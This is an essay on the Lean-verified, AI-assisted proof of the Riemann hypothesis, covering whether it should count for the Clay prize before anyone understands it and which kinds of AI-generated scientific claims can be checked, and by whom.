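A small change can make these statements false. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They include the function ζ(s)(1 − 2⁻ˢ), which is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, where the real part is 0. This zero would make both statements false if they allowed a real part of 0. Artificial Wasteland used Lean to confirm that the restriction is necessary.

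Alpöge calls these results the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much larger families of functions, which the archive does not cover.

### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

A week before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman published an objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he holds that he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

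Friedman grants that Lean does part of a skeptic's job by rejecting any step the prover has not justified, but he finds that it lacks the effect doubting has on the skeptic. Someone who doubts that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points may try to picture a third, and the failed attempt improves their understanding of lines and circles. A certificate of verification would not change how they picture them.

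One reply is that people appeal to an authority when they cannot check a claim, and anyone with a large machine can rerun this check. Sutherland published the exported proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche checks it in less than four minutes on 64 threads, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. A skeptic who distrusts all the kernels in the table could choose from the 36 checkers Breitner counts in a public collection, or write another.

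Checking the proof now also takes less computing. On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a rewritten proof with about 76,000 lines in its shortest edition. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 21 hours for the original on a powerful cloud server. Sutherland also checked the new version, which uses a different release of Mathlib, and noted that nobody had formally shown the underlying definitions to be equivalent.

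The reply answers the objection that people who rerun the check are relying on authority, and to some extent it answers the same objection about those who don't. Most mathematicians will trust Sutherland's report of the check without rerunning it, much as Hardwig described researchers relying on one another's results. But the report is easier to challenge than an expert's opinion, because one reproducible rejection by a sound kernel would refute it.

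Checking a proof in Lean does not satisfy Friedman's standard, which is about what each mathematician has personally understood. Few mathematicians meet that standard for the classification of finite simple groups either. Rerunning con-leche gives a skeptic a strong reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but does not explain why it is true.

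## Must acceptance wait for understanding? The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It had little reason then to ask whether mathematicians must understand a proof before they accept it, because they normally decided whether a proof was right by working through it. Within two days of the release of Levent Alpöge's proof in November 2026, several kernels had accepted it, but Maier reported that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

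Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at negative even numbers, all lie on a single line. If he was right, there is a limit to how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived from the hypothesis in 1976 puts the error in the standard estimate at no more than 1.1 million.

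### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Claude had tried the problem before. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a smaller new result. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two of the company's mathematicians, studied that result to understand it and how it related to earlier work.

Alpöge's four-page note about the full proof gives a timeline from October 6 to November 16. By his account, the last pieces came together late on a Sunday night. He released the proof that Friday, November 20, a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and he denies the cynical explanation for the timing.

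The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis, which bounds the number of points on a curve over a finite field. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point to be counted. For example, (x − 3)¹⁰ has a zero of multiplicity 10 at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at each point, there are at most D/m points. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter bound. If the degree is 1,000 and the multiplicity is 10, there are at most 100 points.

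Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and they can't differentiate a whole number in the usual sense. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X steps.

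Alpöge describes his part mainly as choosing the direction. He had been trying to combine two ideas in a simpler setting, and he steered the work toward a situation where they might apply to the primes. Claude then outpaced him. He admits that he has little mastery of one field the argument depends on, and that some steps in the timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that might make no sense.

He released only the Lean code because he thought it inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable document. In his note, he gave the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages. Maier reports that this length surprised the mathematician Thomas Bloom more than the claim did. Alpöge later admitted that the figure was a joke, since he had made the text as long as he could for fun. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real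 length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long to referee.

### A search for a proof instead of a search through cases

*Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that, before Alpöge and Claude, others had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the line. But there are infinitely many zeros, and nobody had reduced the problem to a finite list like Appel and Haken's, so Alpöge and Claude had to find an argument that covers every zero at once instead of enumerating them.

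A journal or prize committee still faces the same question with this proof as with an exhaustive computation, because it can verify the result mechanically without being able to follow the proof. The question is sharper for Alpöge's proof because people could not yet follow its reasoning. Readers of Appel and Haken's paper could see why checking the configurations would prove the theorem, and had to rely on the computer only for the checking.

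### What the prize rules require

The Clay Institute's current rules date from September 26, 2018. They mention neither computers nor formal proofs, and the word "understanding" does not occur in them. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, the institute may award a prize only if a solution meets four conditions:

1. A "Qualifying Outlet" has published it.
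2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. It has achieved "general acceptance in the global mathematics community".
4. It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

A qualifying outlet is normally a publication of worldwide repute, with named editors and experts in the field who review and verify each paper. The institute may relax these requirements if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct. This could help a formal proof published somewhere unusual, since there would be strong evidence that it was correct.

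To judge general acceptance, the institute may consider the number and quality of the articles, books, conferences and awards that discuss or recognize the solution, along with any other sign of consensus. The solution must survive "rigorous examination" by mathematicians for at least two years. If the institute then decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.

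Clay has broad discretion over the prize. It alone interprets the rules, and it can change them. It does not have to explain its decision to anyone whose solution it has evaluated, and its deliberations normally stay confidential for fifty years.

Alpöge published the code on his own website, so the two-year wait has not begun. If a qualifying journal had published the proof in early December 2026, Clay could have awarded the prize in December 2028 at the earliest. Any time a journal spends on refereeing will push that date back.

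### Clay's statements on Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Riemann hypothesis was the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in 2026. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have solutions that remain smooth. Under Clay's rules, a proof in either direction can win the prize. OpenAI announced a "blowup" result, in which smoothness breaks down.

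In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated September 11, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the problem "has apparently been settled". It hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as mathematicians analyzed the work, described its process as "deliberately unhurried", and promised updates. In November, its list of problems showed Navier–Stokes as "Active" and the Riemann hypothesis still as "Unsolved", according to the Japanese explainer *ミレニアム懸賞問題とは？* (2026) from 科学なるほど新聞.

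The Navier–Stokes result also shows why Clay might hesitate to rely on a formal proof alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof. So, as with the Kepler conjecture, the formal proof does not certify the written argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who writes one for a journal will face it.

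The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to Alpöge's announcement two weeks later, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4. It called the discovery and formal verification of a proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and said it would monitor progress closely. It acknowledged that the prize rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but maintained that their principles were still valid. Those principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

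The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, "We haven't decided," Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The institute neither refused the prize nor gave a date for a decision. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) therefore overstates the case in its headline, since the money was not yet due. A headline from The Decoder, listed in Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), also goes too far in saying that Clay "won't pay until humans understand it".

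The headlines have some basis, because Clay called understanding "required". But Clay did not say whether understanding was required to win the prize or to complete mathematicians' work on the hypothesis.

### The argument for waiting

The case for making the prize depend on understanding can be set out in five steps:

1. Clay offers the prize in order to deepen people's understanding of mathematics.
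2. Learning that the hypothesis is true adds little to that understanding. Most of the gain comes from the ideas in the proof.
3. Mathematicians gain those ideas only when some of them can explain the proof, simplify it and use its methods elsewhere.
4. Nobody can yet do this with Alpöge's proof.
5. Clay should therefore wait until somebody can.

The second and third steps are close to Thurston's view in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought it a mistake to begin by asking how they prove theorems, because doing so would mean assuming that progress consists of proving them.

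Thurston drew partly on his own experience. Early in his career he proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some warned students away from it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He did not think he had exhausted it. He had assumed that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, and had published his results in a form they found hard to absorb. He concluded that they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many others were able to join in.

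The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave another reason for wanting people to work through a proof. In their 1979 paper "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", they argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, looked for simpler versions and connected it with results they already trust. This process is likely to expose mistakes. They doubted that formal proofs about computer programs could earn the same confidence, because such proofs were so long and tedious that nobody would want to read them or discuss them with colleagues.

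Thurston's argument is about what makes a proof valuable, while De Millo and his coauthors asked what makes it believable. The difference matters for Alpöge's proof because there is now another way to make it believable.

### How well the argument holds up

**Clay's purpose.** The first step fits some of Clay's statements better than others. In 2003 the Clay Mathematics Institute listed four aims for the prizes, none of which mentions understanding: to record some of the hardest problems of the time, to recognize historic achievements, to show the public that mathematics still has open problems, and to emphasize the importance of working on the deepest ones.

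In December 2026 Clay listed nearly the same aims, omitting only the first. In the next paragraph it described the problems as focal points for a long struggle to deepen understanding. This plausibly explains why Clay chose these problems. But one declared purpose of the money is to recognize achievements of "historic magnitude", and Clay has already described Alpöge's announcement in much the same terms.

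**The value of the answer.** The second step is convincing for this theorem. Many mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and trillions of zeros supported it. The answer alone would have changed a great deal if the hypothesis had been false. A proof that it is true mostly confirms what they expected, so the new methods matter more than the answer. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine, noted that the proof draws on most of the last fifty years of number theory, which suggests that many specialists could find something useful in it.

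**Whether people must read a proof to trust it.** De Millo and his coauthors were right that people need to scrutinize a result together. Mathematicians did this with Alpöge's proof by examining its statement and checking the proof with several independent programs. They could do so without following the argument.

Expert reading does not guarantee that a proof is correct, as a second claimed proof released the same day shows. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. IANS (2026) presented the two claims as a contest between an AI-assisted approach and human reasoning. Brian Conrad had been reading Masullo's draft for months, according to Torres, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported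 problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians had far better grounds for trusting Alpöge's code, although the draft was much easier to read.

So the argument from reliability gives Clay little reason to wait. But mathematicians have barely begun the rest of the process that De Millo and his coauthors described, in which they simplify a proof and connect it with other work. That part of the process supports Thurston's argument.

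**Progress in explaining the proof.** The fourth step was true in November 2026 but may not stay true for long. The day after the release, Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He expanded it to 265 pages a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two smaller estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright, and works through the simplest case in full.

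A specialist can therefore see roughly how the proof is put together and which parts still need an explanation. This is more than the Lean files alone provide, but well short of a readable proof.

Luke Sernau's rewritten code has a compact edition and a "readable" one of about 300,000 lines. Even the readable edition is less than 2 percent as long as the original, which supports Alpöge's guess that much of his argument was unnecessary. On December 1 the Cambridge mathematician Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge intends to write the proof up properly and give talks about it.

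Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects it to take years to distill the ideas. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from November 20 by how well people had "digested" them. He put a readable proof about Euler's equations for fluids at one end, a readable but incomplete proof about Navier–Stokes in between, and Alpöge's proof at the other end.

### The argument against a separate requirement

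Nobody has to understand the proof to know that the theorem is true. The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in it. Sutherland, who carried out many of the early checks, called the result "an historic moment". If Clay cared only about correctness, it could ask its own experts to repeat the checks and read the formal statement.

Mathematicians can also use the theorem, and results that depend on it, before anyone can explain why it is true. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the classical version now hold unconditionally, including Schoenfeld's bound on the primes.

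In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the divisors of n add up to less than eᵞ n log log n for every n above 5,040, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. At 5,040 the divisors add up to 19,344, slightly more than the limit of about 19,237. At 10,080 they add up to 39,312, below the limit of about 39,877. Volunteers quickly combined Alpöge's code with an existing formal proof of the equivalence, for example, and so obtained a formal proof that Robin's inequality holds for every n above 5,040.

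This weakens the third step of the argument for waiting, because others have already built on the theorem. But they used only its result. Nobody has yet applied a method from the proof to a different problem, as Hales did with the inequality about neighboring balls.

The objection about fairness is harder to answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* page calls the 2018 document "a complete statement of the rules and procedures". A mathematician who relied on it would expect to need only publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. If Clay later refused a solution that met all three conditions because people did not understand it well enough, it would be applying a condition it had never announced.

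Clay could reply that understanding was always part of general acceptance. Its rules require experts to review and verify a solution before publication, and the wider community to examine it rigorously afterward. When the institute wrote those rules, mathematicians would have had to understand a proof to do either. On this view, Clay is only stating a requirement that was once too obvious to mention.

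That is a reasonable account of what the rules' drafters expected, but it does not show that acceptance always depends on understanding. Mathematicians generally accept the classification of finite simple groups, although probably nobody has read the whole proof. Konstantin Kakaes, who covers mathematics and AI for Quanta, predicted on the day of Alpöge's announcement that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, if the code passed its checks. If he is right, Clay can no longer treat acceptance as a sign of understanding.

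### What happened with the Poincaré conjecture

Clay has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) notes that more than seven years passed before Clay awarded him the prize in 2010, which he declined.

During those years other mathematicians wrote out his argument in detail. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they worked through it and published them in a journal in 2008, and John Morgan and Gang Tian published a book explaining it in 2007. Solvers therefore do not have to explain their proofs themselves, and someone else's account could also help Alpöge.

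But Perelman's case does not show which of its two principles Clay was following. Experts had to fill in the details before anyone could be sure his proof was correct, and that work also made it understandable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been shown to be correct but is not understood, so Clay has to decide how much understanding matters by itself.

Clay may never have to choose between the two interpretations of its rules. Journals have their own reasons for wanting an explanation, and the *Annals* policy is written for papers with a human part that referees can check in the traditional way. If a journal publishes a readable account, mathematicians will have two years to study it before Clay can act, and by then the proof will probably satisfy either interpretation. The interpretations would lead to different decisions only if a journal published the formal proof with little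 explanation and, years later, mathematicians were using the theorem without being able to explain it.

Clay should still say now what it would do in that case. "Rigorous human understanding" could mean that one person can explain every step, that a group of specialists can do so together, or that experts know the main ideas and rely on Lean to check the details. The first standard would rule out the classification of finite simple groups. The second seems the most sensible for an argument that draws on so many fields, and it is close to what mathematicians achieved with Perelman's proof.

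### Accepting, publishing and rewarding

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one. Mathematicians need good evidence that a theorem is true before they accept it. Editors also want a proof that readers can learn from before they publish it. A prize committee has to consider what the prize is for and who earned it before awarding it.

| Problem | Accepted as true? | Published? | Clay prize |
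|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | yes, after experts had filled in the details | detailed accounts by other mathematicians | awarded in 2010 and declined |
| Navier–Stokes problem | "apparently" settled, according to Clay in September 2026 | written proof and Lean proof do not correspond | no decision |
| Riemann hypothesis | yes, after checks with several kernels | code on Alpöge's website, without a conventional paper | no decision |

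An institution can give different answers to these questions without contradicting itself. The *Annals* published Hales's paper even though its referees could not certify the whole proof. Its editors could also be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still decline to print 17 million lines of Lean. Clay can treat the hypothesis as proved, wait for a journal to publish an explanation, and decide about the prize money later.

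Aaronson expects the proof to stand because he considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available, but he also writes that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Thurston's argument gives editors a good reason to ask for an explanation and Clay some reason to wait for one, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem or to keep marking results that depend on it as conditional.

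Even if everyone understood the proof, Clay would still have the separate problem of deciding who deserves credit. It may give the prize to one person or divide it among several solvers or their heirs. It must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and it may give those people a share. But the rules refer only to persons, and Alpöge attributes the decisive idea to Claude. If Clay treats understanding as part of the achievement, the people who first make the proof readable may also have a claim. If Clay cannot settle the attribution, it may award no prize, and it could reconsider only two years after new information came to light.

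## Which AI-generated scientific claims can be checked, and by whom

Most claims that AI systems produce are harder to test than Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Like a chess tablebase, that proof covers every case, so nobody has to generalize from examples. A program can check it without judging whether it sounds plausible. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the hypothesis says long before the proof, which left little room to argue about what the result meant.

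AI-generated claims differ in how many of these features they have, and therefore in who can check them.

| Kind of claim | Covers every case? | Mechanical check? | Statement fixed beforehand? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explicit counterexample | yes, since one example is enough | yes | yes | anyone with algebra software |
| recipe that reproduces published data | yes, for those data | yes | yes | any programmer |
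| formal proof | yes | yes | yes, if the definitions are right | anyone with a large enough computer, and a specialist to read the statement |
| written proof | yes, if it is correct | no | usually | a few specialists |
| laboratory finding | no | no | often not | people with the equipment and materials |

### Hard to find, easy to check

On July 20, 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, Alpöge announced another result he had found with Claude, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post on X. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

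The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication of the coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near a given point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

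Terence Tao gives the counterexample on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). With u = 1 + xy, it is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(1 + 3u), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that it sends no two points to the same place. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. At the second point, u is −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer, but algebra software can calculate it. Ramos and colleagues published an independent check, dated the day of the announcement, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

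Tao thinks a brute-force search was unlikely to find the map. For a map of degree seven in three variables, the determinant could have terms of degree up to 18, and all 1,329 coefficients other than the constant term would have to be zero. (Tao writes 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329.) Each of the map's three coordinates has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust to meet those 1,329 conditions.

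The day after the announcement, Tao explained much of why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, it remains clear after a small change which root came from which. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not overall. The difficult part is restricting multiplication to a three-dimensional set that is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao shows by calculation that one such set exists, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

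The example refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open. Anyone could check it at once and experts could study it afterward, so it did not force mathematicians to choose between accepting a result and understanding it, as the Riemann proof did.

### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

A claim about the past can be almost as easy to check if it predicts existing data exactly. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency had supplied a "seed" for each curve without saying where the seeds came from. A seed is a long number whose hash fixes part of the curve's equation. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that produced curves it could break. The best available story was that Jerry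 Solinas, who worked there, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude solved it in less than half an hour. Filippo Valsorda (2026), a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, describes the solution in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The agency's program set a standard random number generator, drand48, to the current time in seconds. It then took each 20 bytes of the generator's output as a possible seed and rejected those that did not give a valid curve.

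Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the claim within two days. If the program starts at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, its 1,842nd attempt is the published seed for P-256, one of the standard curves. The match cannot be a coincidence, because 8,000 attempts from each of the about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 would give roughly 5 × 10¹¹ candidates, compared with about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

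The solution does not explain why NIST's standard and an earlier one used only ten of the 21 seeds in Valsorda's output that pass the known tests. He considered several explanations, but none fit well.

The security conclusion also needs an argument that no program can supply. Valsorda estimates that if the agency could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a method that used 70 bits to plant a weakness, so the discovery rules out that method. It also makes other kinds of deliberate weakness much less plausible, but that judgment depends on what cryptographers know about possible attacks.

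### Seven hundred papers at once

Written proofs have no mechanical check, and AI can now produce them faster than specialists can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. The announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. OpenAI attributes the results to an internal model and says each took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a referee spent only twenty hours on each paper, checking them all would take more than 14,000 hours.

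OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. An undiscovered mistake could likewise affect several papers.

These figures are weak evidence of how reliable the papers are. Three out of 722 is about 0.4 percent, but this is only a minimum unless somebody examines a random sample of the rest. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it released results on roughly 9 percent of them. That percentage measures how often the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing, and a model that solves few problems could still be right whenever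 it claims to have a solution.

Some of the papers came with Lean files. These files help only if they state the paper's main theorem, and Buzzard found that some do not.

### What mathematicians asked for

Before the release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the release.

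If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual process of a preprint, journal submission, and talks. For results that nobody understands yet, it asks AI companies to do more. OpenAI followed part of this advice.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|
| deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls | used a GitHub repository and continued to look for alternatives |
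| give the model's name, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost for each result | called it an internal frontier model, gave ten reasoning summaries and estimates of computing effort |
| formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly what is unfinished | supplied Lean files for many proofs and promised more |
| say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | published statistics on attempted problems |
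| cite earlier ideas and write proofs in the usual style | promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| pay for work on understanding, with nonprofit institutions choosing the projects | promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

The recommendation about failures is the most useful for judging a model, because a company that publishes only its successes can make any model look reliable. OpenAI had already drawn criticism in August from some mathematicians who were unhappy with how it released ten earlier results, according to Howlett in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

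AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI did not stop, and argued that such tests help it develop tools for scientists. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) cites this, calls the release "a demonstration of power", and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI's advisers took a milder view, calling the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

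### Who takes responsibility for an AI-written paper?

The preprint server arXiv and the publisher Springer Nature both decided in January 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. This rule gives readers someone to hold accountable, but a person can vouch for an argument without understanding it, so the rule does not show that anyone has checked the paper. In October 2025, after receiving a large number of submissions that AI had made easy to write, arXiv also stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

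The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which treats responsibility for correctness as one of the values of mathematical research. The declaration warns that AI can produce arguments that look correct but are not, which puts growing pressure on the review system. It says formal proofs can mislead too, because people can mistranslate between the code and the ordinary statement. It also objects that models often fail to cite the work they draw on. The American Mathematical Society's 2017 guidelines do not address AI-written text, but the declaration lists newer material on AI from the society.

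William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences must go further and urgently require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. In his own disclosure, included in the essay, he says he used a model to find and check facts and to recall words, but wrote all the text himself. Such a statement can help a referee decide what to check more closely. It does little for the 722 papers, because their origin was never in doubt and there are too few people to read them.

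Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in late October to discuss how research should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that experts in each subject guide the construction of formal libraries. It also recommends that universities reward a wider range of work and publish databases and exposition alongside papers. More mathematicians might explain an AI's proof if hiring committees rewarded them for it. The participants left publication as a whole to a possible later meeting.

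### Why formalizing everything quickly may not help

Lean can check proofs without referees. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing all of mathematics but warn against having AI do it as quickly as possible. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem that was not seriously in doubt is valuable only if people can use the proof to do more mathematics.

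Avigad and colleagues give an example from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A group of mathematicians was already working on this. They tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional result, but found it easier to discard it and write their own, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues conclude that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

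This conclusion is too strong for new results, and they partly acknowledge that. OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is mostly incomprehensible, by their account, but the accompanying Lean proof left little doubt that the solution is correct. Code that is useless in a library can still show whether a surprising theorem is true. The danger they describe is greater for the existing literature, where hasty work could use up money and discourage people from doing the work properly.

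### Claims that need a laboratory

Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, but it can't be used to determine whether a powder contains a new compound. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models interpreted the X-ray patterns of the products. If a recipe produced too little of the target material, the system proposed another.

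The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with several colleagues, reviewed the claimed products and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They found that the automated analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions did not account for disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own set of positions. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

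Ceder defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but granted that a person could analyze the X-ray data more carefully. Rerunning the laboratory's software would have repeated the mistake, which lay in how it interpreted the patterns. The dispute was also about what counted as a "new material", a term with no fixed meaning that a program could test. The answer depended on whether chemists count ordered and disordered versions of a compound as different, and on which known compounds the software compared with its products. The critics could settle much of this without making the powders again, but only because they were experts in solid-state chemistry and had the X-ray data.

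Researchers can test a laboratory claim more directly if they say beforehand what would count as success. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported in the journal *Cell* that they had used generative AI to design antibiotics. They had 24 of the compounds made and tested them on bacteria. Seven selectively killed or stopped the target bacteria. Two of those also reduced infections in mice; one treated drug-resistant gonorrhea and the other an MRSA skin infection.

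Seven of the 24 compounds succeeded, a rate of 29 percent, but with so few compounds the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 49 percent. The researchers also chose which designs to make, so the rate reflects their choices as well as the AI's. A 29 percent success rate is excellent for deciding which molecule to make next, since a failure uses only some laboratory time, but it would not justify giving an untested molecule to a patient. Mouse experiments cannot show that either compound is safe or effective in people; only clinical trials can.

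### Can AI judge research?

If AI could judge research as well as experts do, it could relieve the shortage of referees. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to choose the proposal that experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored lower.

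With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guessed would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so even 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. A score slightly below 50 percent also doesn't show that a model's taste is worse than random. The experts' preferences are an imperfect standard too, because people agree with them only about three quarters of the time and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research.

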